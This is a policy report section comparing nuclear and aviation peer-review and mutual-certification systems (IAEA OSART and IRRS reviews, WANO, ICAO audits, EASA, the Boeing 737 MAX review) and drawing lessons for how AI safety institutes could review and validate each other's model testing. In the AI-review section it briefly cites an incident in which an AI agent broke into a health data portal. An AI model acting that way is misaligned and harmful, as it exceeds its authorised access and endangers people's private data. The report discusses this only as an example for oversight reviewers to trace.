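The IAEA created its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme in 1982, three years after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983. By October 2021, according to the IAEA (2021), the programme had completed 211 missions at 118 plants in 37 countries.

A plant's operator requests a review 18 to 24 months ahead, through its national regulator or another government body. Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), a team leader and a deputy, both IAEA employees, then spend three days at the plant agreeing on the scope and training its staff in the method. The IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission* requires the plant, its owner or the regulator to confirm that it will finance the review, although the agency can use its Technical Cooperation Fund for eligible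 countries.

The leader then recruits up to 16 outside reviewers, mostly from plants and technical organisations in other countries. Each needs at least ten years in the nuclear field, including five as a supervisor or manager in the area under review. Nobody from the host country may join. Up to three observers come from plants that intend to host a review themselves.

The plant compares itself with the IAEA's standards and sends the team the results at least a month before the visit. It can report its own shortcomings and a plan to fix them, and the team then decides whether the plan is reasonable.

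The visit lasts two and a half weeks, and the review itself typically takes nine days of that. The team covers at least ten areas, including management, maintenance, chemistry and emergency planning. Reviewers read procedures and interview staff, but their priority is to watch people work. Each reviewer has a counterpart from the plant, and every afternoon the two go through the day's observations and try to agree on the facts. A plant employee also attends the team's daily meetings and can point out misunderstandings.

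Suppose a reviewer sees technicians skip the same step in a valve test three times. The team would write one sentence describing the underlying problem, perhaps that supervisors don't check whether staff follow procedures, then list the facts and state the possible consequence for safety. A more serious finding leads to a recommendation (the plant "should" do something) and a lesser one to a suggestion (it "should consider" doing something). The team states what the plant should achieve and lets the plant choose how. It can base findings only on the IAEA's safety standards and certain publications of the International Labour Office, so a reviewer cannot demand that the plant copy the reviewer's own plant.

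The plant and the regulator can comment on the report before the IAEA completes it. At first only they and the agency's staff can read it, but the IAEA lifts this restriction after 90 days unless the state objects.

Between 12 and 18 months after the visit, one to four of the original reviewers return with the team's leaders for four or five days. They judge whether the plant has resolved each issue, made satisfactory progress on it or done too little. The team that returned to Ostrovets in Belarus had six members, two from the IAEA and the others from Armenia, Belgium, France and Ukraine, according to World Nuclear News' *International team notes improvements at Ostrovets*. If a plant has done too little on many issues, the IAEA recommends that the state invite another follow-up a year later.

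The programme's outside reviewers do about as much work each year as five full-time staff, not counting preparation and follow-up visits. The programme averaged about 5.5 missions a year up to 2021. With 16 outside reviewers on each for two and a half weeks, that comes to 5.5 × 16 × 2.5 = 220 working weeks a year. The work is shared among as many as 88 specialists, who together know far more about reactor chemistry, maintenance and emergency planning than any five permanent employees could.

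### Reviews of the regulators

In 2006, the IAEA began offering a similar review of national regulators, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). A senior regulator from another member state leads the team, which typically has 12 to 21 experts, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines*. National regulators tell the agency which of their staff are available. Before the visit, the host completes a self-assessment, which can take nine months or more, and the IAEA can postpone the visit if the self-assessment is too poor to review. The agency recommends a full review every ten years, with a follow-up two to four years after each. Nicic (2016) counted 56 initial missions and 16 follow-ups between 2006 and 2015 in *The Role of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*.

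Even rival powers lend experts to the same review team. The 20 outside experts who spent 12 days reviewing China's nuclear regulator included Russians, Americans and Britons, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. Studying how a regulator works reveals much less sensitive information than examining a weapons design or a company's unreleased AI model would.

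The United States also hosted a review in 2010, when 20 experts visited the NRC, its nuclear regulator, for two weeks. They made two recommendations and 20 suggestions and identified 25 good practices. A team of five returned in 2014. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) says such counts should not be compared between countries, because they do not measure a regulator's quality.

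The EU's nuclear safety directive requires member states to complete a peer review every ten years, and IAEA officials told NucNet that the IRRS had become their "preferred choice" (NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service in Improving*). The IAEA still reviews a state only when invited, but the directive gives member states a reason to invite it.

### The operators' own pool

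The companies that run nuclear plants also review one another. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they concluded that an accident at one plant would harm them all. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. WANO now has more than 125 members with over 460 reactors. Its first international review team visited the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992.

WANO visits plants more regularly than the IAEA does. It used to review each plant every six years and now does so every four, with a follow-up after two (Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*). By contrast, the Paks plant hosted invited OSART teams from the IAEA in 1988, 2001 and 2014, thirteen years apart (Nuclear Engineering International's *Paks safety review completed*). WANO also collects about 60 performance indicators from each reactor every quarter, such as whether maintenance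 backlogs are growing (World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*).

WANO keeps its findings confidential. Peter Prozesky, then its chief executive, defended this policy in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, saying "We can be far more aggressive and forthright in what we write" and that plant staff might hide their weaknesses if they expected the public to read about them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO's governors debated at length whether to publish the reviews. They decided to explain publicly how the association works but keep the findings confidential. Members still learn how others are performing because chief executives share results at closed meetings, which Prozesky said puts pressure on those who have fallen behind.

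He also said that the IAEA has to publish what its OSART teams find. That overstates the difference between the IAEA and WANO, since a state can keep an OSART report restricted. His claim that secrecy produces blunter reports is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without reading WANO's reports.

### Peer review under a treaty

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires its members to take part in peer reviews of documents, not plants. Before each review meeting, every member submits a report on its nuclear safety. The other members read it and send written questions, then discuss it with the country's officials in Vienna.

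At the tenth meeting, in April 2026, the members split into seven groups and discussed the reports over five days. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) shows that 87 of the 98 members attended and 79 gave presentations, so each group had to cover more than two countries a day. The groups recorded 164 challenges, 57 suggestions and 207 areas of good performance, and had to agree on every country's review by consensus. The country under review belongs to the group, so it could presumably resist wording it disliked.

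Despite the legal duty, participation was uneven. Thirteen members submitted no report, though this matters less because none of them has nuclear power plants. Eleven more, including China, submitted theirs late. Thirty-three members asked no written questions, while the other 65 asked 5,481, an average of about 84 each. All but 79 of the questions received an answer. The members responded to this record by encouraging fuller participation and asking for more training before the next meeting.

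### What the reviews achieve

Plants usually act on OSART teams' findings. The IAEA found that they had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95% of issues by the follow-up visit, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. But the IAEA was assessing its own programme, and "satisfactory progress" can mean that work is unfinished. The figure also doesn't account for problems the reviewers missed. Japan's experience is more useful for understanding those, because an accident later exposed serious weaknesses in a regulator that the IAEA had reviewed.

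#### Japan before and after Fukushima

Ten experts from nine countries, led by a French regulator, spent six days in June 2007 reviewing Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Japan had asked them to cover the safety of nuclear power plants but not radiation protection. They praised the country's legal framework as comprehensive and found that Japan had thoroughly investigated major events at its plants.

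Some of the reviewers' advice addressed real weaknesses. They urged Japan to clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, and to keep relations with industry "frank and open yet formal". Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, told reporters in 2016 that the reviewers had also criticised the inspection system and that Japan had never acted on this criticism (Claims Journal (2016)).

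NISA was part of the ministry responsible for energy supply, within the agency that planned that supply, as the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* explains. Yet none of the 2007 team's five high-priority pieces of advice called for moving NISA out.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A team of nearly 20 foreign experts then spent a week in Japan for the IAEA. They said that the tsunami hazard had been underestimated and that the regulator needed to be independent (Tanaka, 2011, *IAEA experts point to tsunami risks, regulatory body independence*). A Japanese investigation commission went further and described the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, as "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering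 International.

Blaming the 2007 team for missing the tsunami risk would be unfair, because an IRRS team examines how a regulator is organised and how it works, and does not recalculate wave heights at each plant. The team's remit did include the regulator's closeness to the industry it supervised. The team saw enough to give advice about relations with industry, but its main findings did not convey how serious the problem was.

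Japan's handling of the review made it less useful. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan later complained that the review had been limited in scope and that the government had not asked for the follow-up. It contrasted this with Sweden, where the head of the nuclear regulator had sought an outside review of its work and acted on the advice. The IAEA now encourages hosts to invite a follow-up within four years, which would have given Japan until June 2011, three months after the accident. A follow-up before the accident could have shown that the inspection problem remained, though it might still have missed the tsunami risk.

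After the accident, Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator and invited a much broader review. The 13-day mission, described in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), also covered research reactors, the fuel cycle, waste and emergency preparedness. Philippe Jamet, who led the team, said publicly that the inspection rules were too rigid and that "inspectors should be allowed to go where they want". This time Japan hosted a follow-up, described in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020).

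### Arguments about voluntary review

Critics can object that reviewers will go easy on their hosts, because they share a profession and the reviewers' own plant or agency may receive a team one day. The IAEA's rules reduce this risk but can't remove it. They exclude the host's nationals, mix reviewers from different countries and require each finding to be tied to a written standard. The 2007 review of Japan doesn't show whether reviewers go easy on colleagues, since politeness could explain its result, but so could the short visit and narrow scope.

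Hosts also choose the timing. IAEA inspectors can sometimes arrive at a few hours' notice, while a plant that requests an OSART has at least a year and a half to prepare. It can repair what visitors would notice and postpone its invitation during a bad year. The usual reply is that preparation is much of the benefit, because fixing a fault before the team arrives still makes the plant safer. That holds for plants whose managers want to improve, but some plants may never invite a team, which is why WANO's fixed cycle and the EU's ten-year rule are valuable.

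The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can compel a fix. The national regulator is part of the answer for a plant, because it receives the OSART report and can use its legal powers to enforce the advice. When the regulator itself needs to change, as in Japan, the review depends on the government, public pressure or the regulator's willingness to change.

Operators have more reason to be candid in a voluntary review, because they have asked for help and don't expect to be fined for showing visitors what is going wrong. Complete secrecy would encourage the most candour, but other governments can't rely on a report they aren't allowed to read. The IAEA's 90-day rule is a reasonable compromise, since it gives the host time to start repairs before the report becomes public.

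The reviewers' employers benefit too. A maintenance manager who spends two and a half weeks at a foreign plant comes home having seen another way to do the job. This partly makes up for the manager's absence, which is why operators keep lending experts.

### What AI institutes could copy

AI institutes could set up such reviews without a treaty, because an OSART review needs only an invitation and a team. An institute could assess itself, host five or six testers from other countries for a week, and invite two of them back a year later. The first visit would take about six person-weeks of the visitors' time, compared with 26 for one six-month secondment. Visitors who studied only the host's tests of public models would also avoid most of the access problems of a secondment.

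Reviews would also be easier to schedule than shared model testing, because they don't have to coincide with a model's release. Institutes could plan them far ahead, as the IAEA does with OSART missions, and choose quieter months.

AI institutes lack standards to review against. The best-practice document that the international network completed in July 2026 covers only automated tests, but it would be enough for a first visit. Reviewers could check, for example, whether the host keeps complete logs and compares its automatic judges with human ones. They would also learn where the document is vague, just as the IAEA uses its missions to find gaps in its own standards.

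The table adapts several OSART review areas to AI. It is an illustration, since nuclear and AI organisations differ in many ways.

| Area | At an AI developer | At an AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Who can delay a release, and whether anyone ever has | Whether outside officials can change or withhold findings |
| Training | How staff learn to handle dangerous tests | How testers learn to bring out a model's full abilities |
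| Operations | Whether staff follow the rules on access to unreleased models | Whether two testers given the same task get the same score |
| Technical support | Which changes to a model lead to new safety tests | How staff find faults in test software |
| Learning from experience | What changed after an incident | Whether the institute corrects reports based on faulty tests |
| Emergencies | Who can shut a model down, and how quickly | Whom the institute warns about an urgent flaw |

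At an AI developer, reviewers could start from a real incident, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health data portal in June 2026, and trace who learned of it, when, and what the company did next. They could also watch a shutdown drill, which can reveal problems that don't show up in a written policy. Because the company would make many of the decisions at headquarters, the IAEA's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022) offer a closer model than a visit to a power plant.

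Developers would be harder to persuade than institutes. A nuclear operator can show its maintenance methods to a plant abroad without losing customers, but AI companies compete for the same customers worldwide. They would probably refuse reviewers from a rival company, so governments would have to supply the team, and its members would need to promise not to use what they saw commercially. Some companies might still want WANO's terms, which keep all findings secret. Governments could accept that for technical details but ask for a public summary, with the 90-day rule as the default.

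Reviewers could use this method to judge how a company decides whether to release a model. That process probably changes more slowly than the models do, and a score on a cyber test does not reveal it. Reviewers could not certify a particular model this way, because the developer might replace it before they finished the report.

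## How aviation authorities share inspectors and accept each other's tests

A state that hosts a nuclear peer review still licenses its own plants, and its neighbours don't have to rely on the result. Aviation authorities, by contrast, must rely on one another because airliners cross borders every day. When a Kenyan airliner lands in Paris, French officials accept the certificates it carries instead of testing the aircraft themselves.

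The legal basis for this is the Chicago Convention of 1944. An aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness from its country of registration. Other member countries must recognise that certificate if the issuing country's requirements meet minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montréal, adopts those standards and audits states' ability to enforce them.

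National or regional authorities, not ICAO, approve aircraft and inspect airlines. The authority in the manufacturer's home country checks each new design and issues a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design. For Boeing, this authority is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Aviation authorities pool their work by lending auditors to ICAO, by setting up joint regulators and by accepting each other's certificates.

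### Auditors on loan to ICAO

ICAO began its audit programme in 1999, after a rise in accidents. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 member states, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The auditors examine governments rather than airlines, checking, for example, whether a state has an up-to-date aviation law, enough qualified inspectors, and a working procedure for making an operator fix a fault.

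The 2022–2024 audits used a list of 790 standard questions in eight areas, including pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. If a state can't show enough evidence on a question, the auditors mark it unsatisfactory. The state's score is

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions / applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a country that builds no aircraft, and it satisfies the auditors on 490, it scores 70%. Each question counts equally, so a country could score well overall and still fail on something vital. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions with the greatest effect on safety, and flags the worst problems as "significant safety concerns".

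The average score was 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. In January 2026, FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026) reported it as 70%. States do best on airworthiness (82.5%) and worst on accident investigation (56.1%). The score for qualified technical staff rose more than that of any other element of oversight, from 48.5% to 63.2%, but it is still among the lowest. Many countries still have too few trained inspectors, even though the industry has had them for decades.

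ICAO's own staff can't meet the demand for audits either, so it asks states to nominate experts for short secondments. At the end of 2024 it had 114 auditors on its roster, only 14 of whom could audit accident investigation. Eight countries, including the United States and China, also lent it people for longer periods, as did the European Union's aviation agency. Of the 114 auditors on the roster, 77 were at least 50 years old and two were under 40, but AI testing is too new to have many people with such long experience.

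The nomination process used to be so slow that a backlog built up. Under a new system that ICAO planned to launch in August 2026, candidates manage their own applications, and ICAO considers only those with the specialities and languages it lacks, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). An AI roster could use the same rule to avoid adding more cyber specialists when it is short of chemists.

#### What an audit score is worth

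Anyone can compare countries' scores in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, but some scores are old. ICAO's map of its work from 2022 to 2024 shows 36 audits, not counting six narrower ones and 15 visits to check whether countries had fixed problems. At that rate of 12 a year, auditing all 193 members would take about 16 years. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the programme in 2026, has said that ICAO needs to consider time limits for old results.

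Scores can also change a lot between audits. In the ten years to 2024, scores rose in 50 repeat audits, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. The mean change was only (50 × 20.76 − 39 × 15.34) / 89 = 4.94 points because the rises and falls partly offset each other. A government that relied on a neighbour's ten-year-old score could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its current one.

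Nigeria raised its score quickly. It scored 70.12% in 2023, and an ICAO team returned in April 2026 to collect evidence that it had carried out its improvement plans, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* reported a new score of 91.45%. BusinessDay's aviation correspondent, Okeke-Korieocha, reported that a West African regional body had lent Nigeria experts before and during the visit. Shared experts can therefore help a country correct its faults as well as find them.

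A higher audit score may partly reflect better paperwork. ICAO complains that some states write guidance for their inspectors that mirrors the audit questions but doesn't explain what to check or how.

States can also postpone an audit. ICAO counted ten postponements from 2022 to 2024 and seven in 2025, a year in which it completed 20 activities. ICAO can urge a state to cooperate but has no power to enter the country. The pressure comes from other governments, which can keep out airlines from countries that supervise them badly. After ICAO's auditors found a significant safety concern in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights.

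### One regulator for six small states

Dominica, an island country of about 71,000 people, is one of six member states that ICAO has never audited. It would struggle to employ a specialist for each of the eight audit areas. It shares a regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA), with five other countries: Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. ICAO lists these six states as ECCAA's members, and together they have about 585,000 people, based on figures from a presentation about ECCAA by MacPhail.

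If each of the six islands needed just one specialist in each of the eight areas, they would need 48 people between them, while a shared team might manage with eight. Such a saving is more realistic here than in AI testing, because inspectors can visit the islands one after another, whereas countries testing a new AI model would all need the experts when it comes out.

ECCAA's powers come from a treaty that each country wrote into its own law. Heads of government decided in 2002 to create an autonomous, self-financing body, and their governments signed the agreement in October 2003, according to ECCAA (2005). The Parliament of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority Agreement Act* (2021) provides for a council of aviation ministers and a board of directors. Under the Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia's *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2021), a single director general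 issues licences and certificates for all the participating states, so the islands share legal decisions as well as inspectors.

ECCAA's members also share a reputation. The FAA rates whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and in 2020 it downgraded ECCAA to its lower category. Searchlight's *ECCAA aims to return to Tier One status* (2022) quotes an ECCAA official as saying that some member countries may have met the requirements while others were "well below" them. The members responded in 2022 by signing a declaration that they would harmonise their laws, which still differed despite the shared regulator, and give ECCAA more power.

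It also did not end the shortage of staff. ICAO's *Proposal for Sharing ANS Human Resources* describes how eastern Caribbean states struggle to find experienced people for every part of air navigation, and suggests that they share or pool them. Pooling makes better use of the specialists a region has, but it does not provide expertise that none of its countries have.

#### The East African alternative

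East African countries chose a looser arrangement. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda founded the Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency (CASSOA) in 2007, three years after a conference in Montréal recommended that states pool their resources (Akandonda, 2017). The agency now has eight members. According to African Pilot's *East African Community Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency (EAC-CASSOA)*, it advises national authorities, harmonises their rules and helps them share staff. The national authorities keep the power to issue certificates.

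ICAO's *Support Provided to EAC Partner States by EAC CASSOA* explains that, under its Inspector Sharing Scheme, CASSOA arranges for members to borrow technical staff from each other when they lack particular skills. CASSOA also runs a common examination system for aviation professionals. A common qualification makes lending easier because the borrowing authority knows what the visitor has learned, but AI testers don't have one.

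CASSOA has been short of money. When it had five members, they gave it $2.2 million a year, or $440,000 each if they paid equally. Its director said this was too little, according to The New Times' *Shortage of funds hinders regional civil aviation body operations*. In 2019 the agency was consulting airlines, airports and others about a levy (CASSOA, 2019). A levy would make it less dependent on governments' annual budgets, but the industry it helps to regulate would then be paying for it.

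ICAO now assesses regional bodies as well as states. It assessed CASSOA's general arrangements and its work on airworthiness in 2024. The assessment is voluntary and the regional body pays for it, but a good score gives member states a reason to trust the inspectors they borrow.

A state keeps its legal duties when it delegates work to a regional body. ICAO holds that each state remains responsible for safety and needs enough staff of its own to deal with the regional body and use the information it sends. For the same reason, the 60-person option in the earlier count of AI testers had each of ten states keep one reviewer in each field.

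### Europe's path from common rules to a common agency

European authorities worked together for more than thirty years before they shared a regulator with legal powers. In 1970 several of them formed what became the Joint Aviation Authorities, at first to write common rules for large aircraft and engines. Companies in different countries were building aircraft together, so it made little sense for each country to apply its own standards to the same aircraft.

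The Joint Aviation Authorities later organised certification teams of specialists from several national authorities. But the organisation could only recommend that its members approve a design. Each national authority issued its own certificate and could add conditions, so a manufacturer that satisfied the team might still face extra demands in one country.

The European Union created the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2002, and it began work the next year. EASA certifies aircraft designs for all member states. National authorities still license most airlines and issue certificates for individual aircraft, and EASA inspects how well they do so. The Joint Aviation Authorities closed in 2009. EASA's current legal basis is a 2018 EU regulation, according to ICAO's *Basic Information about RSOOs*. The regulation also established a voluntary pool of inspectors from whom a national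 authority can request help.

The order of these steps matters for AI. Europe's authorities first agreed on technical rules, then tested aircraft together, and finally gave up national decisions. They also had an EU legislature that could bind their governments. The international network of AI institutes has no such legislature. A joint regulator can also be hard to leave. When Britain left EASA at the end of 2020, its national authority had to take back oversight of aircraft design, which EASA had handled for 17 years.

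### Accepting another authority's certificate

Repeating the FAA's whole investigation would take a country that buys Boeings years of work for each design, so aviation authorities sign bilateral agreements on how far they will rely on each other. The agreement between the United States and the European Union took effect in 2011.

The aviation authority in the manufacturer's home country carries out the full certification. For many routine approvals, a foreign authority accepts the result without a technical review. For a new or greatly changed aircraft, it does a selective review, called validation, before issuing its own certificate. Validation covers points such as new features, differences between the two authorities' rules, and problems that earlier aircraft had.

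Validation saves much labour because the second authority does not check everything, but someone has to recognise which features need a second look. If the manufacturer describes an important new feature as routine and the first authority accepts that description, the second may never ask about it.

Most foreign authorities relied on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA approved the first version in March 2017, nearly five years after Boeing applied, and EASA and other authorities soon approved it too. MAX jets crashed after taking off from Jakarta in October 2018, flown by Lion Air, and from Addis Ababa in March 2019, flown by Ethiopian Airlines. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

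### How the 737 MAX passed

The MAX was the fourth generation of the Boeing 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its bigger engines and other changes affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In certain conditions, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser much further.

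In both crashes, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down when it should not have. The FAA (2021) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated nose-down commands as the first two safety issues in its own review.

Boeing itself did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. US law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and most aviation authorities delegate work in a similar way. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined how this had worked on the MAX. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit for delegated approvals. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing programme.

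The FAA first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing and later delegated more. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. The international team found signs that Boeing's approvers were under undue pressure, and that internal procedures discouraged them from contacting FAA engineers directly.

Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but Boeing had described it piecemeal in several documents that went to separate groups, and failed to update some of them when it extended MCAS to low speeds. In early 2016 the description of MCAS disappeared from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of it. The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

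#### Four seconds

Boeing also relied on an assumption about pilots' reaction times that nobody had properly tested. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to notice a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should easily be able to correct. If the pilot took nine seconds, it would move 2.4 degrees, and MCAS could then start again.

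The team found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three-second part dated from the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight, also know which fault is coming and how to respond. In a NASA study, airline pilots took much longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

The assumption was even less safe in countries that relied on the American certificate. US airlines could hire only pilots with a full airline licence and 1,500 hours' experience, but some other countries allowed co-pilots with a lower licence. A foreign authority could therefore accept the FAA's result without realising that it depended on an assumption about American pilots, although this does not show that inexperience caused the crashes. AI test results can also depend on local conditions, as the international network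 found when it tested the same models in ten languages.

### The joint review of 2019

After the second crash, the FAA invited foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The resulting Joint Authorities Technical Review had a chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA, and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

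The FAA left its own staff who had certified the MAX out of the review. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired it. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, Hart (2019) said he took no pay from the FAA for the role, to keep the review objective. He also said no aviation regulator had ever before volunteered for such a review of its certification process and then made it public.

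The team divided into seven groups, on subjects such as the regulations, Boeing's engineering methods and delegation. It met three times in Seattle, for four weeks in total, and exchanged documents between meetings. With 28 members, the meetings took at most 112 person-weeks, or a little over two years' work for one person. That is very little compared with a certification that lasted nearly five years, but the team could concentrate on one system that had already failed.

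#### What the reviewers could see

Boeing and FAA staff briefed the reviewers, who spent two weeks going through certification documents at Boeing. The reviewers also used the company's engineering simulator and noticed that the wheel pilots turn by hand to move the stabiliser needed less force than in the real aircraft, so the simulator could make a dangerous situation look easier to correct.

Boeing opened these files to officials from Europe, home of its competitor Airbus, from Brazil, home of Embraer, and from China, which was developing its own airliner. Boeing had a strong reason to cooperate, because governments had grounded the MAX and it needed their confidence to sell the plane again. An AI developer whose model is already earning money has no comparable reason to open its files to foreign officials.

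The reviewers still could not see what Boeing had told the FAA in some early briefings about MCAS, and restrictions on sharing information from the ongoing accident investigations slowed them down. Although the team drew experts from eleven organisations, none was a maintenance expert, so it couldn't judge whether the training for mechanics was adequate and had to recommend that the FAA study the question. Such gaps can occur when nobody chooses a team's members to match the skills the job requires.

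#### What they recommended

The team made twelve main recommendations, several of which would apply to any complicated technology:

- **Test the whole system after a change.** Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for modified aircraft, but those rules let them concentrate on the parts that had changed. They missed how the changes affected one another and the crew.
- **Base assumptions about users on evidence.** The FAA should set pilots' reaction times from scientific studies that allow for surprise and other alarms.
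- **Keep enough experts in government.** The FAA needed enough experienced engineers that a staff shortage would never force it to delegate a decision.
- **Protect the people who do delegated work.** Boeing's approvers should be able to speak to the FAA without fear of punishment.
- **Share safety information after an accident.** Foreign authorities depended on the FAA to act in their interest, and when it told them little, they had to speculate.

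The FAA did not require the members to agree, so they could make criticisms that a consensus might have softened. The drawback is that nobody recorded how many members supported each recommendation. Boeing and the FAA could check the facts before publication but did not choose the conclusions. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the result as a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among regulators.

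The FAA also limited the review to examining the certification process. Each authority had to decide for itself when the MAX could fly again.

### How foreign authorities changed their reliance

Before the MAX, other countries usually followed the manufacturer's home authority when deciding whether to ground an aircraft. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March, a day before the FAA. Hart thought countries would decide for themselves more often in future. He told the Senate that the two airliners the FAA had grounded in the previous forty years had mechanical or electrical faults, whereas the MAX's problem was in how the aircraft and its pilots interacted. Every country that trains pilots therefore had a reason to take part in the decision.

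EASA insisted on approving Boeing's design changes to the MAX itself rather than relying on the FAA's approval. It also carried out a wider review of the aircraft, and its own pilots flew the modified MAX in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft that November, and EASA and the Canadian authority followed in January 2021. Airlines in China did not resume MAX passenger flights until January 2023.

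The extra reviews made some difference. Unlike the FAA, EASA and Canada let pilots switch off a false stall warning that shakes the control column, because it could distract them in an emergency. EASA also temporarily banned the MAX from certain high-precision approaches on autopilot. But all three authorities accepted the same basic repair, in which MCAS compares two sensors and no longer repeats its commands in the same way.

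In early 2021 EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that his agency would do more independent reviews of American projects. The US Congress had passed a law tightening the FAA's control over the work it delegated to companies, including which employees could do it. European and American authorities kept their mutual acceptance agreement but examined the new and critical parts of each design more closely.

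### Lessons for accepting AI test results

Hart expected aviation authorities to delegate more because they increasingly struggle to hire and keep leading technologists. AI institutes have the same difficulty. If CAISI has about thirty staff, it has about six for each of the five companies that had signed testing agreements by May 2026. An institute with so few people needs the developer to tell it which features are new, and a foreign government that accepts its findings also depends on what the developer disclosed.

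Suppose a new AI model has 100 serious flaws, and the first institute to test it misses ten. If nine other governments accept its report, all ten governments miss the same ten flaws. A second institute that works independently and also misses one flaw in ten would leave only one undiscovered. But suppose the first institute missed five of the flaws because the developer never mentioned the features that caused them. The second institute would probably miss those five too and find most of the other five, leaving five or six undiscovered. A second test is therefore much more useful if the testers get their information from more than one source.

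#### Validation instead of repetition

AI institutes could adapt validation to check one another without repeating every test. In the earlier example, ten institutes each need two people in each of five fields, or 100 people in total, to test everything separately. Instead, one institute's team of ten could run all the tests, and each of the other nine institutes could use two people to repeat the tests in one field. This would take 10 + (9 × 2) = 28 people, and the nine institutes could divide the fields so that each field gets at least one independent check.

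AI institutes would need a rule for choosing which tests to repeat. The joint review noted that some aviation authorities decide which items to examine based on past experience and how critical or novel the items are. An AI institute might choose to retest a new ability to control other software, a field in which earlier reports had been wrong, or the model's behaviour in the institute's national language. It should also ask the first team to list its assumptions, including how much computing the testers allowed and how skilled they assumed an attacker would be.

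A developer that updates a model slightly may ask an institute to test only the change, as Boeing did when it modified the 737. But the change might interact with an older feature in a way that neither the original test nor the test of the change would reveal. Retesting the whole model costs more, but institutes could do so after a fixed number of updates, or whenever the developer gives the model new tools.

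#### Standards and a certificate to fly

Aviation's system works because a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner to a passenger airline without a certificate. This requirement gives the home authority a right to see the design and creates a reason to consult foreign authorities. A developer in the United States or Britain can release an AI model without any government's certificate, so an institute that finds a serious flaw has no certificate to withhold.

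Authorities also agree on the safety standards aircraft must meet. American and European rules for large aircraft are very similar after decades of joint work. They specify how likely a dangerous failure is allowed to be, whereas the AI institutes' common guidance sets no pass mark.

An aircraft design also stays in use for decades, so spending five years certifying it can be worthwhile, but developers may replace an AI model within months. Validation would better suit things that last, such as an institute's test software, methods and staff training. ICAO similarly audits whether an authority can be relied on and leaves individual aircraft to that authority.

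When a certified aircraft proves dangerous, authorities can ground the whole fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of the second crash. A developer can similarly withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. But if the developer has published the weights, other people keep their copies, and a government that accepted a mistaken test cannot recall them.

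## Joint testing between rivals, from the 1988 nuclear experiment to the United States and China

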